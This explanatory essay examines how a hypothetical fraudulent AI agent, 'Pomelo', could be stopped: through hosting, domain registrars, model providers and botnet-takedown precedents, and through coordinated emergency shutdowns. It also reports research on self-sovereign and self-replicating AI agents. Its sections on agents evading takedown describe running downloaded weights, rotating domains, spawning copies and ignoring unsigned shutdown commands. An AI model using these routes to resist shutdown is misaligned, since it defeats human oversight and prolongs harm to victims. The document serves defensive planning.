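A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads the file can run the model without an account. Deleting the file from a website stops new downloads there but leaves every existing copy working. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but people kept sharing the file.

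A developer that has released a model's weights can end a user's licence, which gives the developer a reason to sue but doesn't disable the model. It can also publish a safer version, but Pomelo's operator doesn't have to install it. If every useful model were available only through hosting providers, those providers could together stop Pomelo from planning. Once good weights are public, they can only make its planning more expensive or less competent.

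Running a model takes hardware, though. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, they would cost $624 a day, which Pomelo could pay from its $4,000 in daily takings. A model with 30 billion weights could also invent confirmation numbers, and when compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer.

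An operator who switches to running downloaded model weights no longer depends on the model provider but depends more on whoever supplies the computers. If those computers are in the operator's home, the only outside suppliers are the internet and electricity companies, and neither is likely to disconnect a household because of an agent's hotel booking.

### Servers

The hosting company is the most useful of these companies to persuade because it can shut down the program. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to accept electronic notices of illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address. The company must decide in a timely way, though the law sets no fixed deadline, and must give the customer reasons for any restriction. A host that knows about illegal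 content and doesn't act quickly can become liable for it, so most hosts will at least read a well-documented notice.

American law has a detailed notice procedure for copyright, but nothing as specific for ordinary fraud. The accused customer can send the host a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the accuser sues. A hotel could use this procedure to get its photographs removed if Pomelo had copied them, but Pomelo could keep selling rooms without them.

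The host should switch the server off but keep a copy of its disk, because deleting everything destroys evidence. The disk may show whom Pomelo cheated. It may also contain the wallet's private key, which would let investigators with a court order move ether that no issuer can freeze.

Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints. CyberBunker operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany until police raided it in September 2019, after investigating for nearly five years. Investigators can also ask the larger networks that connect such a host to the rest of the internet to drop it. This can be much faster, but it disconnects any honest customers too.

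Checking whether the old address still answers is not enough to confirm a takedown, because Pomelo may have moved to another server. New messages signed with its key, or new payments into its wallet, would be good evidence that something is still running.

### How a domain name stops working

Customers reach Pomelo through a domain name that a registrar sold it. A registry keeps the master list of all names with the same ending, such as `.com`. When a customer types the name, a computer called a resolver uses the registry's servers to find the name's own directory server, then looks up Pomelo's network address there.

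The registrar can suspend an agent's domain name by setting its status to clientHold, and the registry can do the same with serverHold. The registry then stops publishing the name, and new lookups fail. A resolver that looked it up recently may keep the old answer, for up to two days with `.com`. The hold status appears in the public registration record, so anyone can confirm the suspension before all customers notice it. The suspension also disables any did:web identifier at that name.

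Redirecting the domain name often helps victims more than disabling it. The registrar or registry changes the domain's name server so that visitors land on a page warning them about the fraud. A customer who sees only an error may assume that Pomelo is having technical trouble and try again later.

A government can also seize a domain name, usually by getting a court to order the registry to hand over control. Verisign, an American company, runs `.com`, so American courts can order the seizure of a `.com` name wherever its owner or registrar is. In February 2012 the authorities seized bodog.com, a gambling site, through Verisign, although the registrar was Canadian.

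Owners can find it hard to get a seized domain name back. American officials seized dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement in November 2010 and returned it about a year later without bringing charges. A business that depended on its domain name would probably not have survived the wait.

### What registrars have to do about abuse

Most registrars and registries have contracts with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. Since 5 April 2024, these contracts have required them to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain name for one of five kinds of abuse. ICANN's *Advisory* lists them as malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of the other four.

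It is doubtful that Pomelo qualifies. Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information, for instance with an email that pretends to come from their bank or a copy of its website. Pomelo sells under its own name, and its customers intend to pay it. The duty would almost certainly apply if Pomelo's page instead imitated a well-known hotel chain to collect card numbers. NiceNIC, a registrar, excludes general fraud allegations and consumer disputes from the definition. Pomelo's registrar must investigate reports of abuse and could still suspend the name under its own terms, but the 2024 duty might not compel it to act.

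ICANN sets no deadline for registrars, because the right response depends on the harm and on who else a suspension would hurt. In one ICANN example, a five-day-old name hosts only a fake bank login page, and its address is going out in text messages. The registrar suspends the name within two business days. In another, someone has put a phishing page on one franchisee's part of a car dealer's three-year-old site. Suspending the name would also cut off the dealer's email and every other franchisee, so the registrar tells the dealer to remove the page, within three business days. These times are illustrations, and a registrar may need to act faster where people face imminent harm.

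If a dishonest agent rents a page on a website builder's domain, the complaint should go to the builder. The registrar can suspend only the whole domain name, which would take down the pages of all the builder's customers.

Registrars must let people report abuse without logging in and must send a receipt, which is worth keeping as evidence for a later complaint to ICANN. In April and May 2024, ICANN received 1,558 complaints about abuse and closed 1,382 of them as unactionable, mostly because the sender hadn't shown that they had complained to the registrar or registry first. It opened 40 investigations under the new duties in the same period. Over about two years it opened nearly 530, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domain names, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. That is roughly 47 names per investigation, so ICANN seems more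 useful against a registrar that habitually ignores abuse than against a single name.

ICANN is trying to find such registrars without waiting for complaints. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) sets out reviews of companies where abuse is concentrated or that are slow to deal with it. According to Realtime Register, an ICANN working group is also discussing whether evidence against one domain name should lead a registrar to check others associated with it. Such checks would help if Pomelo's operator had bought twenty names from one account, but they could also include honest customers who merely use the same reseller.

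The police have a quicker route to registrars than the public does. Registrars must keep a contact available to the authorities around the clock, according to SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*. Under their contracts, someone with the power to act must also review well-founded police reports of illegal activity within 24 hours. These reports don't have to fit the five categories, so Pomelo's victims would do better to go through the police if they can get an officer to take up the case.

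None of this covers names with country endings such as `.de` or `.ru`, where the national registry sets the rules.

### Why ICANN wouldn't disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking the domain endings `.ru`, `.рф` and `.su`, helping to revoke web certificates for names under them, and shutting down the root servers in Russia. Root servers are the computers where a name lookup begins.

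ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority", as Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports. Part of the request was also beyond ICANN's control, because independent operators run the root servers and other companies issue the certificates, as internetnews.me notes. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes Marby's broader reason, that ICANN exists to make the internet work and others shouldn't use its coordinating role to stop it from working.

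Several registrars, including Namecheap, IONOS and GoDaddy, restricted business with Russia on their own judgment, even though ICANN, which coordinated them, stayed neutral. Murphy (2022) also reports that 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a shared list of sanctioned names and addresses. Each network could have chosen whether to block them.

I think ICANN was right to refuse, given that removing `.ru` would also have disconnected Russian hospitals and critics of the war.

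### Names on a blockchain

Pomelo's operator could also choose a name that no registrar controls, such as `pomelo.eth` from the Ethereum Name Service. The name is a record in a smart contract, and only someone with the right key can change where it points. No company can put the name on hold, although it lapses if nobody pays the yearly fee.

These names are harder to use. ICANN hasn't added `.eth` to the domain name system, so an ordinary resolver returns an error. A visitor needs a browser that supports such names, an add-on, or a gateway, which is a website that reads the blockchain record and displays the page. This leaves several places to block Pomelo:

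- A browser maker can show a warning before the page loads. Chrome, Firefox and Safari already do this for ordinary addresses on Google's list of dangerous sites.
- A gateway's operator can refuse to display the page.
- A resolver can refuse to look up the gateway, which has an ordinary domain name, but this blocks every other page the gateway displays.

In 2022, the registration of the gateway domain eth.link lapsed while the man who could renew it was in prison, and the registrar GoDaddy let the name go to a new buyer. The developers of the Ethereum Name Service had to get an injunction from an American court to recover it.

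A determined visitor can switch browsers or gateways in a minute, but most people looking for a cheap hotel won't. Other agents can read the contract directly, find the wallet that `pomelo.eth` points to, and pay it without loading a web page. With a blockchain name, Pomelo would therefore lose most of its human customers but hardly any of its automated ones.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

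So far Pomelo's operator has paid the bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an agent that earns its own keep and needs no continuing human help. They describe four levels:

1. A human sponsor supplies the accounts and money, and can end the agent by closing them.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host or account.
3. The agent rents other servers and starts copies of itself, so losing one server doesn't end it.
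4. The agent also rewrites its own code and tactics when companies find ways to block it.

Level 2 requires expected income to at least cover the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and another system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. Together, these figures would leave about $32 a week for everything else, but they come from different systems, so this is only a sign that breaking even is plausible. In a 2025 test of freelance projects, the agents they cite completed only 2.5 percent, although models have improved a great deal since then.

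At level 3, the agent's survival depends on whether it starts copies faster than other people remove them. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and hosts remove each one after 20. If these events are independent, the chance that the whole family eventually dies out is

`(removal rate / copying rate)^n = (0.05 / 0.1)^n`

where *n* is the number of copies at the start. One copy has a 50 percent chance of dying out, but five have only about a 3 percent chance. If hosts instead removed each copy after 5 days, the family would be certain to die out eventually. Hosts could do better still by comparing records and removing many copies at once, which the formula doesn't allow for.

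Conway's Automaton, open-source software released in February 2026, is an attempt at such an agent. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that it regularly checks its wallet, cuts its spending when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can buy servers and model access from Conway Cloud, which accepts stablecoins and requires no account or identity documents. Christopher adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could do this at a meaningful scale.

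A company can disconnect a customer without knowing the customer's name. An Automaton has no human paying its bills, but it still depends on Conway Cloud, on whoever supplies Conway Cloud's machines and models, and on a stablecoin issuer that could freeze its wallet. If it uses an ordinary domain name, it also depends on a registrar.

Special hardware can remove another form of control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a 2026 paper on agents that outlive their owners, describes agents that generate their keys inside a sealed part of a chip. According to the paper, nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place. Seizing the disk therefore wouldn't recover the wallet's key. Whoever owns the machine can still unplug it, but if other machines on the network would run the agent, somebody has to persuade their owners not to run it.

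The paper's example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. Some have already died out. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects rely on selling novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

They conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. That seems right, because an agent with downloaded weights needs only one willing host. But they acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and they document no agent that rebuilt itself unaided after a takedown cut off its server and model account. Their claim that wallets can't be disabled at the protocol level is less convincing, since Sui's validators did almost exactly that to the Cetus thieves.

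Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the Automaton because it lengthens the time between an AI's action and a human's response. In practice, if nobody reads an agent's mail, a complaint that would have embarrassed an honest operator into stopping the agent has to go to its suppliers instead.

### When the hosting company refuses

Suppose Pomelo's victims write to all three companies on Monday morning, and the hosting company never answers.

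The model provider finds the false confirmation numbers in its logs and closes the account that evening. Pomelo stops answering customers' questions, but its booking page keeps taking payments because it is an ordinary program that doesn't need a model. On Tuesday the operator installs a downloaded model on the same server, and Pomelo starts answering questions again, slightly less fluently.

The registrar decides that this isn't phishing but suspends the name on Wednesday for breaking the registrar's terms. The operator buys a new name for $12 from another registrar and points it at the same server. Suppose each new name brings in nothing for three days, until customers start to find it, and then $4,000 a day for two days before its registrar suspends it. Pomelo now makes $8,000 every five days, an average of $1,600 a day instead of $4,000. If browsers began warning visitors within half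 a day of the first sale, Pomelo would make $2,000 every three and a half days, or about $571 a day. A server and a new name cost far less than that, so Pomelo would probably carry on.

The victims can ask the networks that connect the hosting company to the internet to cut it off, but those networks are unlikely to disconnect a whole company over one hotel agent. The police may be able to get a court order if the host is in their country; otherwise, they will need help from abroad. Meanwhile, search engines can drop each new domain name as it appears, without the host's consent, so that fewer customers find Pomelo.

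The host's refusal matters most because Pomelo's program is still running on the host's machine, and the registrar and model provider can only make Pomelo harder to find or less capable. A refusal from the registrar would have been easier to overcome. The victims could have gone to the registry, and if the host had cooperated, the domain name would have led to a server that was switched off anyway. If the model provider had been the one to refuse, the victims could have had the host switch off the server.

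## What botnet disruption shows about stopping software on many machines

Pomelo runs on one rented server, so its victims have to persuade only one hosting company to shut it down. If it ran on 100,000 computers whose owners didn't know it was there, nobody could contact them all. Police and security companies have had this problem with botnets for about twenty years. They have often cut criminals off from hundreds of thousands of computers at once, but cleaning those computers usually takes much longer. In three of the five cases below, the botnet was active again within a year.

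### How defenders disrupt a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly checks for instructions, such as to send spam or steal bank passwords. In the simplest design, it gets them from a command server, which it finds through a domain name or network address stored in the software.

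| Method | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the control address | Bots contact the defenders' computer, called a sinkhole, instead of the criminals' | The software on every infected computer |
| Seizing the servers | Criminals can't give orders, and police get evidence | The same software, which may look for another server |
| Removing the software remotely | Infected computers delete it | The weakness that let it in |
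| Arresting the operators | The people most likely to rebuild the botnet can't | The software, and any partners who have a copy |
| Repairing the weakness | The software can't get in again the same way | Copies that are already running |

Defenders can also use a sinkhole to count infections, because it records the internet address of each bot that contacts it. The count is rough because fifty infected computers in an office may share one address, and a single home computer may use several in a month.

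### Conficker: 50,000 names a day

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but a security company estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January. Each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them. The worm's unknown author could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to send the computers new instructions.

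Researchers also worked out the calculation and began registering the names first. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology for ICANN, one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. By February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, several domain registries and several academics had joined the effort. They became the Conficker Working Group, a volunteer group with no authority over anyone.

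Conficker's author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the vast majority did. Some wanted a court order first, and a few said that registering the names would break their national rules.

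On 1 April the group blocked every name, but at that volume even a 99.99 percent success rate would leave five names open each day. In March, when the daily list was far shorter, the group had missed two names, which let more computers pick up the new version. In all, nearly a million computers switched to it.

Some of the calculated names already belonged to real businesses. Millions of infected computers were due to contact a Southwest Airlines address on 13 March, which might have overwhelmed its website, but the airline redirected the address in time. The group took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and returned them quickly when their owners complained.

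The group's members thought their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. The author's last known update, on 8 April 2009, passed directly between infected computers, so it didn't need a domain name. For a month, it installed a spam program and fake security warnings.

Members said their biggest failure was not cleaning infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had taken over the control addresses, although the attackers had long abandoned them. The study found no evidence that the leading national clean-up programmes, which The Register (2015) lists as Australia's, Germany's and Ireland's, had made a difference. Most owners probably had little reason to act because the worm was idle.

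### Gameover Zeus: no central server

Gameover Zeus stole banking passwords from between 500,000 and a million computers, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Its bots passed commands to one another, so police couldn't disable it by seizing one server.

In late May 2014, American court orders allowed the FBI and its partners to redirect the bots' requests to substitute servers. About a dozen companies and police from more than ten countries helped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the FBI could record the addresses of computers that contacted the substitute servers, so that others could help the owners remove the software. The FBI did not look at the contents of the victims' computers.

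By July, all or nearly all the active bots communicated only with the substitute server, and the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). The defenders had therefore taken control of a network that had no central server, but they still depended on internet providers and owners to clean the infected computers.

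On 10 July, about five weeks after the police operation became public, the criminals started again by emailing out a new version of Gameover Zeus (Krebs on Security, 2014). Sophos explains that the new version used central servers instead of the peer-to-peer design, while the old network stayed under the defenders' control. Security Affairs reports that Arbor Networks, a security company, soon counted 12,353 internet addresses in the new botnet, between 1 and 3 percent of the old one's estimated size. American prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run Gameover Zeus, but they couldn't arrest him in Russia.

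### Emotet: a million copies removed by one command

Emotet spread through email attachments and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected at some point since April 2020.

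The police replaced the malicious program on the servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. The file also contained a timer that triggered Emotet's removal at 1 p.m. on 25 April, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. SecurityWeek put the number of computers at roughly one million.

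Removing Emotet through its own servers was much faster than waiting for a million owners to act, and it worked because Emotet's copies installed whatever those servers sent them. But it didn't remove other malicious software that had arrived through Emotet.

Emotet returned on 14 November, less than ten months after the police had seized its servers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a disruption in October 2020, when a group of companies took down 94 percent of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in the following 11 months.

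Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 bots in the new Emotet by March 2022, roughly 8 percent of the earlier total, though over a shorter period. Police had stopped Emotet for ten months, and it stayed much smaller for at least a few months after it returned. That seems well worth the effort, since Emotet had done hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, but police would have needed to disable TrickBot as well to make the disruption last.

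### Glupteba: a fallback on the Bitcoin ledger

The Glupteba botnet had infected more than a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021. Google closed the accounts that the criminals used to spread it, and infrastructure companies took down its servers and put warning pages in front of its domain names. Google also sued two people in Russia. DLA Piper's *Google files groundbreaking civil suit to disrupt massive botnet* (2021) presents the case as an example of private companies acting against cybercrime without the police.

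Google warned at the outset that the operators would probably try to regain control of the botnet. *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* explains that when the usual servers didn't respond, bots looked for a new address in the operators' latest Bitcoin transactions. No company can delete a Bitcoin transaction, but the ledger is public, so researchers could also read the new addresses and ask the companies that provided them to take them down.

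A year later Google reported 78 percent fewer infected computers (Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*). But the security company Nozomi Networks found a larger campaign that began in June 2022 (The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet*, 2022). It used ten times as many command servers hidden behind the anonymity network Tor as the 2021 campaign.

Google and Nozomi could both be right, because Google counted infected computers and Nozomi counted servers. Google also acknowledged that the operators were active again on some devices and on other companies' platforms. The fallback kept the botnet running, but apparently didn't regain most of the computers it had lost.

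The court ruled for Google by default and ordered the defendants and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees, because they had tried to mislead the court, but the ruling didn't send anyone to prison.

### PlugX: asking each country for permission

The disruption of PlugX, which ended in January 2025, is among the best documented of recent years, with detailed accounts in American court papers and from the French security company involved. PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers. One version, which the US Justice Department attributes to hackers working for China's government, spread by copying itself onto USB drives.

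The operators of the PlugX malware had abandoned one of its control addresses. In September 2023 the French company Sekoia took over that address for $7 and found as many as 100,000 internet addresses contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have removed many copies immediately. It didn't, because it had no right to change strangers' computers in more than 170 countries, and it offered each country's authorities the choice of whether to go ahead.

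French police began removing PlugX in July 2024. For computers in the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants, starting in August, and first tested the removal command to make sure it wouldn't damage anything else. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The command couldn't clean USB drives that weren't plugged in, so some computers may have been reinfected.

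### Who may change a stranger's computer

These operations relied on different legal powers, and the ones that changed the most computers didn't always have the clearest authority.

| Operation | What defenders changed | Authority they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Domain names, nearly all of them unused | The registries' consent, or in some countries a court order |
| Gameover Zeus | Where bots sent their requests | American civil and criminal court orders, and help from police abroad |
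| Emotet | The malicious program on victims' computers | Police powers in the countries where the servers stood |
| Glupteba | Google accounts, servers and domain names | Google's own terms, other companies' cooperation and a civil lawsuit |
| PlugX | The malicious program on victims' computers | Warrants in the United States, and each government's decision elsewhere |

A private company that removes malicious software from a stranger's computer may be committing a crime. American law forbids unauthorised access to computers, even with good intentions, and British law is much the same. Both allow authorised police work.

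Before December 2016, American judges could generally issue warrants only for their own districts, which was impractical for a botnet. Now one judge can authorise remote searches of infected computers in five or more districts. That doesn't give the FBI permission to alter computers in other countries, such as Brazil. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets police in one country read data stored in another if someone with lawful authority over the data consents, but it gives them no general power to delete anything there.

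The Emotet operation partly avoided this problem. European police changed a file on servers in their own countries, and the infected computers downloaded it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds that the operation affected only what the criminals had installed, not the owners' information. This is a sensible limit, but police software still ran on computers in countries that had taken no part in the decision. If it had crashed a hospital's computer in one of them, the fact that the computer had downloaded the file itself would have been a weak defence.

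I think the best compromise is to ask for permission in advance. Governments could agree on which kinds of removal they would accept from one another, require tests beforehand, and promise to notify owners afterwards. Sekoia's approach respected every country's law, but the first removals came about ten months after it took over the address.

### Models that copy themselves

A botnet's software does what people programmed or told it to do. An AI model that installed copies of itself on other people's machines and decided for itself what to do next would be more worrying. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests of this ability. None of the five leading models they tried posed a credible threat, but the models succeeded at many of the separate steps.

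The concern has since extended to models small enough to run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, conclude that a self-replicating program of this kind would be hard to stop because no one could turn it off from a single place. They expect it to spread slowly, doubling over a period of days. Small models still made mistakes when combining all the steps, and only larger ones completed the process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

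Critics think this exaggerates the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what its headline suggested. The target machines required no login, for instance. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the study discloses this, and that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. These are good reasons to doubt the timetable, but such a program would be no easier to stop if somebody eventually built one.

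### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

Suppose the number of copies doubles every *T* days when nobody interferes. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each day. If defenders remove a share *r* of the copies at the end of each day, the number holds steady when

`2^(1/T) × (1 − r) = 1, so r = 1 − 2^(−1/T)`

If the number of copies doubles every three days, defenders must remove about 21 percent of them each day (*r*) to keep the number constant. For example, 10,000 copies become about 12,600 in a day, so defenders must remove 2,600 to get back to 10,000. If they remove only 10 percent a day, the number still doubles every five and a half days. If they remove 25 percent a day, it halves about every 12 days.

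Voluntary cleaning has never come close to the rate needed. The 31 percent drop in Gameover Zeus infections took about six weeks, which is 0.9 percent a day. Conficker infections in the median country fell by 37 percent in a year, according to a passage from the study by Asghari and colleagues quoted by pewpewpew (2015) in the forum thread *vintage botnets*. That is about 0.13 percent a day, or roughly one-160th of the rate needed. The Emotet uninstallation was easily fast enough, but only because police controlled the servers that sent commands to every copy.

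Repairing the weakness that lets copies in reduces how fast defenders must remove them. If copies look for new machines at random and defenders repair half of the vulnerable ones, each copy spreads to a new machine about half as often. The doubling time rises to six days, and removing 11 percent of copies a day holds the number steady. If defenders repair three-quarters, removing less than 6 percent a day is enough. Manufacturers who can update their devices automatically could therefore help more than people removing individual copies.

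Starting early also matters a great deal. If the number of copies doubled every three days, 100 copies would become about 102,000 in the thirty days officials might spend working out whose permission they needed. Growth would slow as the program ran out of suitable devices, but by then it might be on most of them.

### What carries over to AI agents

Methods for disrupting botnets should work fairly well against an agent whose copies depend on something they share. Suppose Pomelo's operator runs 200 copies of it on hacked computers, and each copy checks the same address every hour for hotel prices and the current wallet. Defenders who took over that address could count the copies and stop them from receiving updates.

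They might not be able to tell the copies to shut down, though. Conficker accepted only updates signed with what was presumably its author's private key, so the Working Group could block the author's orders but couldn't send any of its own. Pomelo's copies could check signatures in the same way, using the key pair that already lets honest customers recognise Pomelo, and ignore shutdown commands from the police.

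Cutting an agent off from its operator may also achieve less than cutting off an ordinary bot. Conficker mostly sat idle without instructions, but a copy of Pomelo with its own model could keep selling imaginary rooms because it can plan the next step itself. Zhou and Freeman add that, unlike ordinary malicious software, a self-copying model could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. It might also look for another way in after defenders repaired the first, which would make repair less effective than the calculation above assumes.

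Defenders would have some advantages too. Even a compressed model usually takes up several gigabytes, thousands of times more than typical malicious software. An internet provider should find it easier to detect a model being copied to a television box, and running the model may slow the device enough for its owner to notice. An owner whose television keeps freezing has more reason to reset or replace it than the owner of a computer with an idle worm.

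Defenders would also find it harder to measure their progress. A sinkhole can count Conficker infections years later because infected computers still contact the old addresses. Defenders would have to count copies that never contact a shared address some other way, perhaps by testing a random sample of devices with their owners' permission. If they found one copy in a sample of 10,000 devices, the best estimate for 100 million similar devices would be 10,000 copies, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred to more than 50,000. They would need a much larger sample to tell whether they were removing 21 percent of the copies a day or 10 percent.

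## Deciding on an emergency shutdown across many operators

Pomelo cheats one customer at a time, which alone would never justify an emergency shutdown. But suppose its operator slips hidden instructions into an update of a free hotel-price tool that 3,000 other agents use. The instructions tell each agent to send customers' deposits to Pomelo's wallet and to pass the instructions on to any agent it works with. The 3,000 agents belong to 200 honest operators on several platforms in a dozen countries, and their customers lose a total of $40,000 an hour.

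Each operator can stop its own agents, and each platform can remove the tool from its own listings. But an operator that acts alone may still deal with other operators' agents that carry the instructions, and agents can still get the tool from platforms that haven't removed it. The operators and platforms need to act together, but nobody has the authority to make them.

### No forum and no legal cover

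Reid and colleagues list emergency shutdown across many operators among the unsolved problems of open environments. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a model registry or a large marketplace, no single operator can halt it. The parts of a solution already exist, since stock exchanges can halt trading, registries can withdraw a bad release, and security teams can coordinate a response. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business.

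An operator that stops its own agent mainly risks breaking promises to its customers. Companies that agree to cut off somebody else's agent risk more, because its owner could sue them for breach of contract or for interfering with its other contracts. If they compete with the owner, their agreement could also look like an illegal boycott.

A 1996 American law shields online services and makers of filtering software that block material they consider objectionable. In 2009 an appeals court applied it to the security company Kaspersky, whose software had blocked programs from an advertising company, Zango. Ten years later the same court let a competitor's lawsuit proceed against another security company, Malwarebytes, because it alleged that Malwarebytes had blocked rival products to hurt competition. A separate law, passed in 2015, protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information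 about cyber threats, but not over switching anything off. A booking site that refuses the poisoned tool on its own judgment therefore has a reasonable defence, but two hundred companies that agree to halt one another's agents would have a much weaker one.

Contracts could fill part of the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme whose members agree in advance that a revocation will reach all of them and on what claims anyone can make afterwards. Each member's own software carries out the revocation, so no central operator needs access to everyone's systems. The scheme can also require several separately run parties to approve a serious action before it goes ahead. The agreement would settle most disputes between members, but someone who never signed it, such as a hotel guest, would have to rely on ordinary law. The paper acknowledges that its claims about preventing failures still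 need a formal specification and that a working system has yet to be measured.

### Six decisions to make beforehand

Operators who want to halt agents together have to settle six matters, preferably before they need to. For the hotel-price tool, a sensible set of answers might be:

1. Who may trigger a halt: a committee of 12 people from different companies and countries, any three of whom can order a short one.
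2. On what evidence: two members must call the tool separately and find the hidden instructions. A test that anyone can repeat is better than a pile of complaints, which Pomelo's operator could fake.
3. How widely: members block the tool, and leave the agents running.
4. For how long: two hours, after which the block ends by itself unless nine committee members vote to extend it.
5. Who reviews it: three people who didn't order the halt, within a day.
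6. Who pays for a mistake: a fund to which all 200 operators contribute.

The choice of scope matters most. If each agent brings in $20 an hour, halting all 3,000 would cost their operators $60,000 an hour, which is more than Pomelo is stealing. A full halt would therefore lose money even if everyone were certain that the tool was poisoned. Blocking only the tool might cost $2 per agent, because the agents would find prices more slowly, or $6,000 an hour in total. If the block stops all the theft, it is worthwhile when

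`40,000p > 6,000`

where *p* is the probability that the tool is poisoned. So *p* must be above 15 percent. If the agents have already passed the instructions to one another, blocking the tool might stop only a quarter of the theft, and *p* would have to be above 60 percent. The operators would then do better to hold payments to unfamiliar wallets. A full halt makes more sense when the harm is growing quickly or nobody can reverse it.

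A wrongful two-hour block would cost $12,000, or $60 for each of the 200 operators. Paying this from a shared fund seems better than making committee members personally liable, because members would be reluctant to sign a block if they could lose their homes over an honest mistake. Members who act in bad faith should still pay for the damage themselves.

### Who should hold the switch

| Who decides | Likely speed | Main weakness |
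|---|---|---|
| One key holder | Minutes, if awake | One theft, bribe or threat is enough |
| A committee that needs several signatures | About an hour | Too few members may answer, or too many may share an employer |
| Token holders, by vote | Days | Anyone with enough money can buy votes, and the target can watch the vote |
| A court | Hours for an urgent order, often weeks | Its orders bind only people and companies within its reach |
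| Each relying party for itself | Minutes for some, never for others | Coverage is patchy |

Letting a single key holder order a shutdown is the fastest option and the easiest to corrupt. This arrangement is tolerable only when the key authorizes very little, such as blocking one tool for an hour.

Token holders vote too slowly to order a halt. Even Sui's quick vote took two days. An attacker can also take over an emergency vote. In April 2022, someone borrowed about a billion dollars for the length of a single transaction and used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. That was enough to use the project's emergency procedure to pass a proposal that sent its funds to the attacker. The project lost about $182 million. Votes work better for lasting decisions, such as what to do with seized money, where a delay of some weeks does little harm.

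A court can compel a company that refuses to cooperate, which none of the others can do. It is also the best available reviewer, because judges have to give reasons and the losing side can appeal. But the 200 operators are in a dozen countries, and a judge in one country can't give orders to operators in the others.

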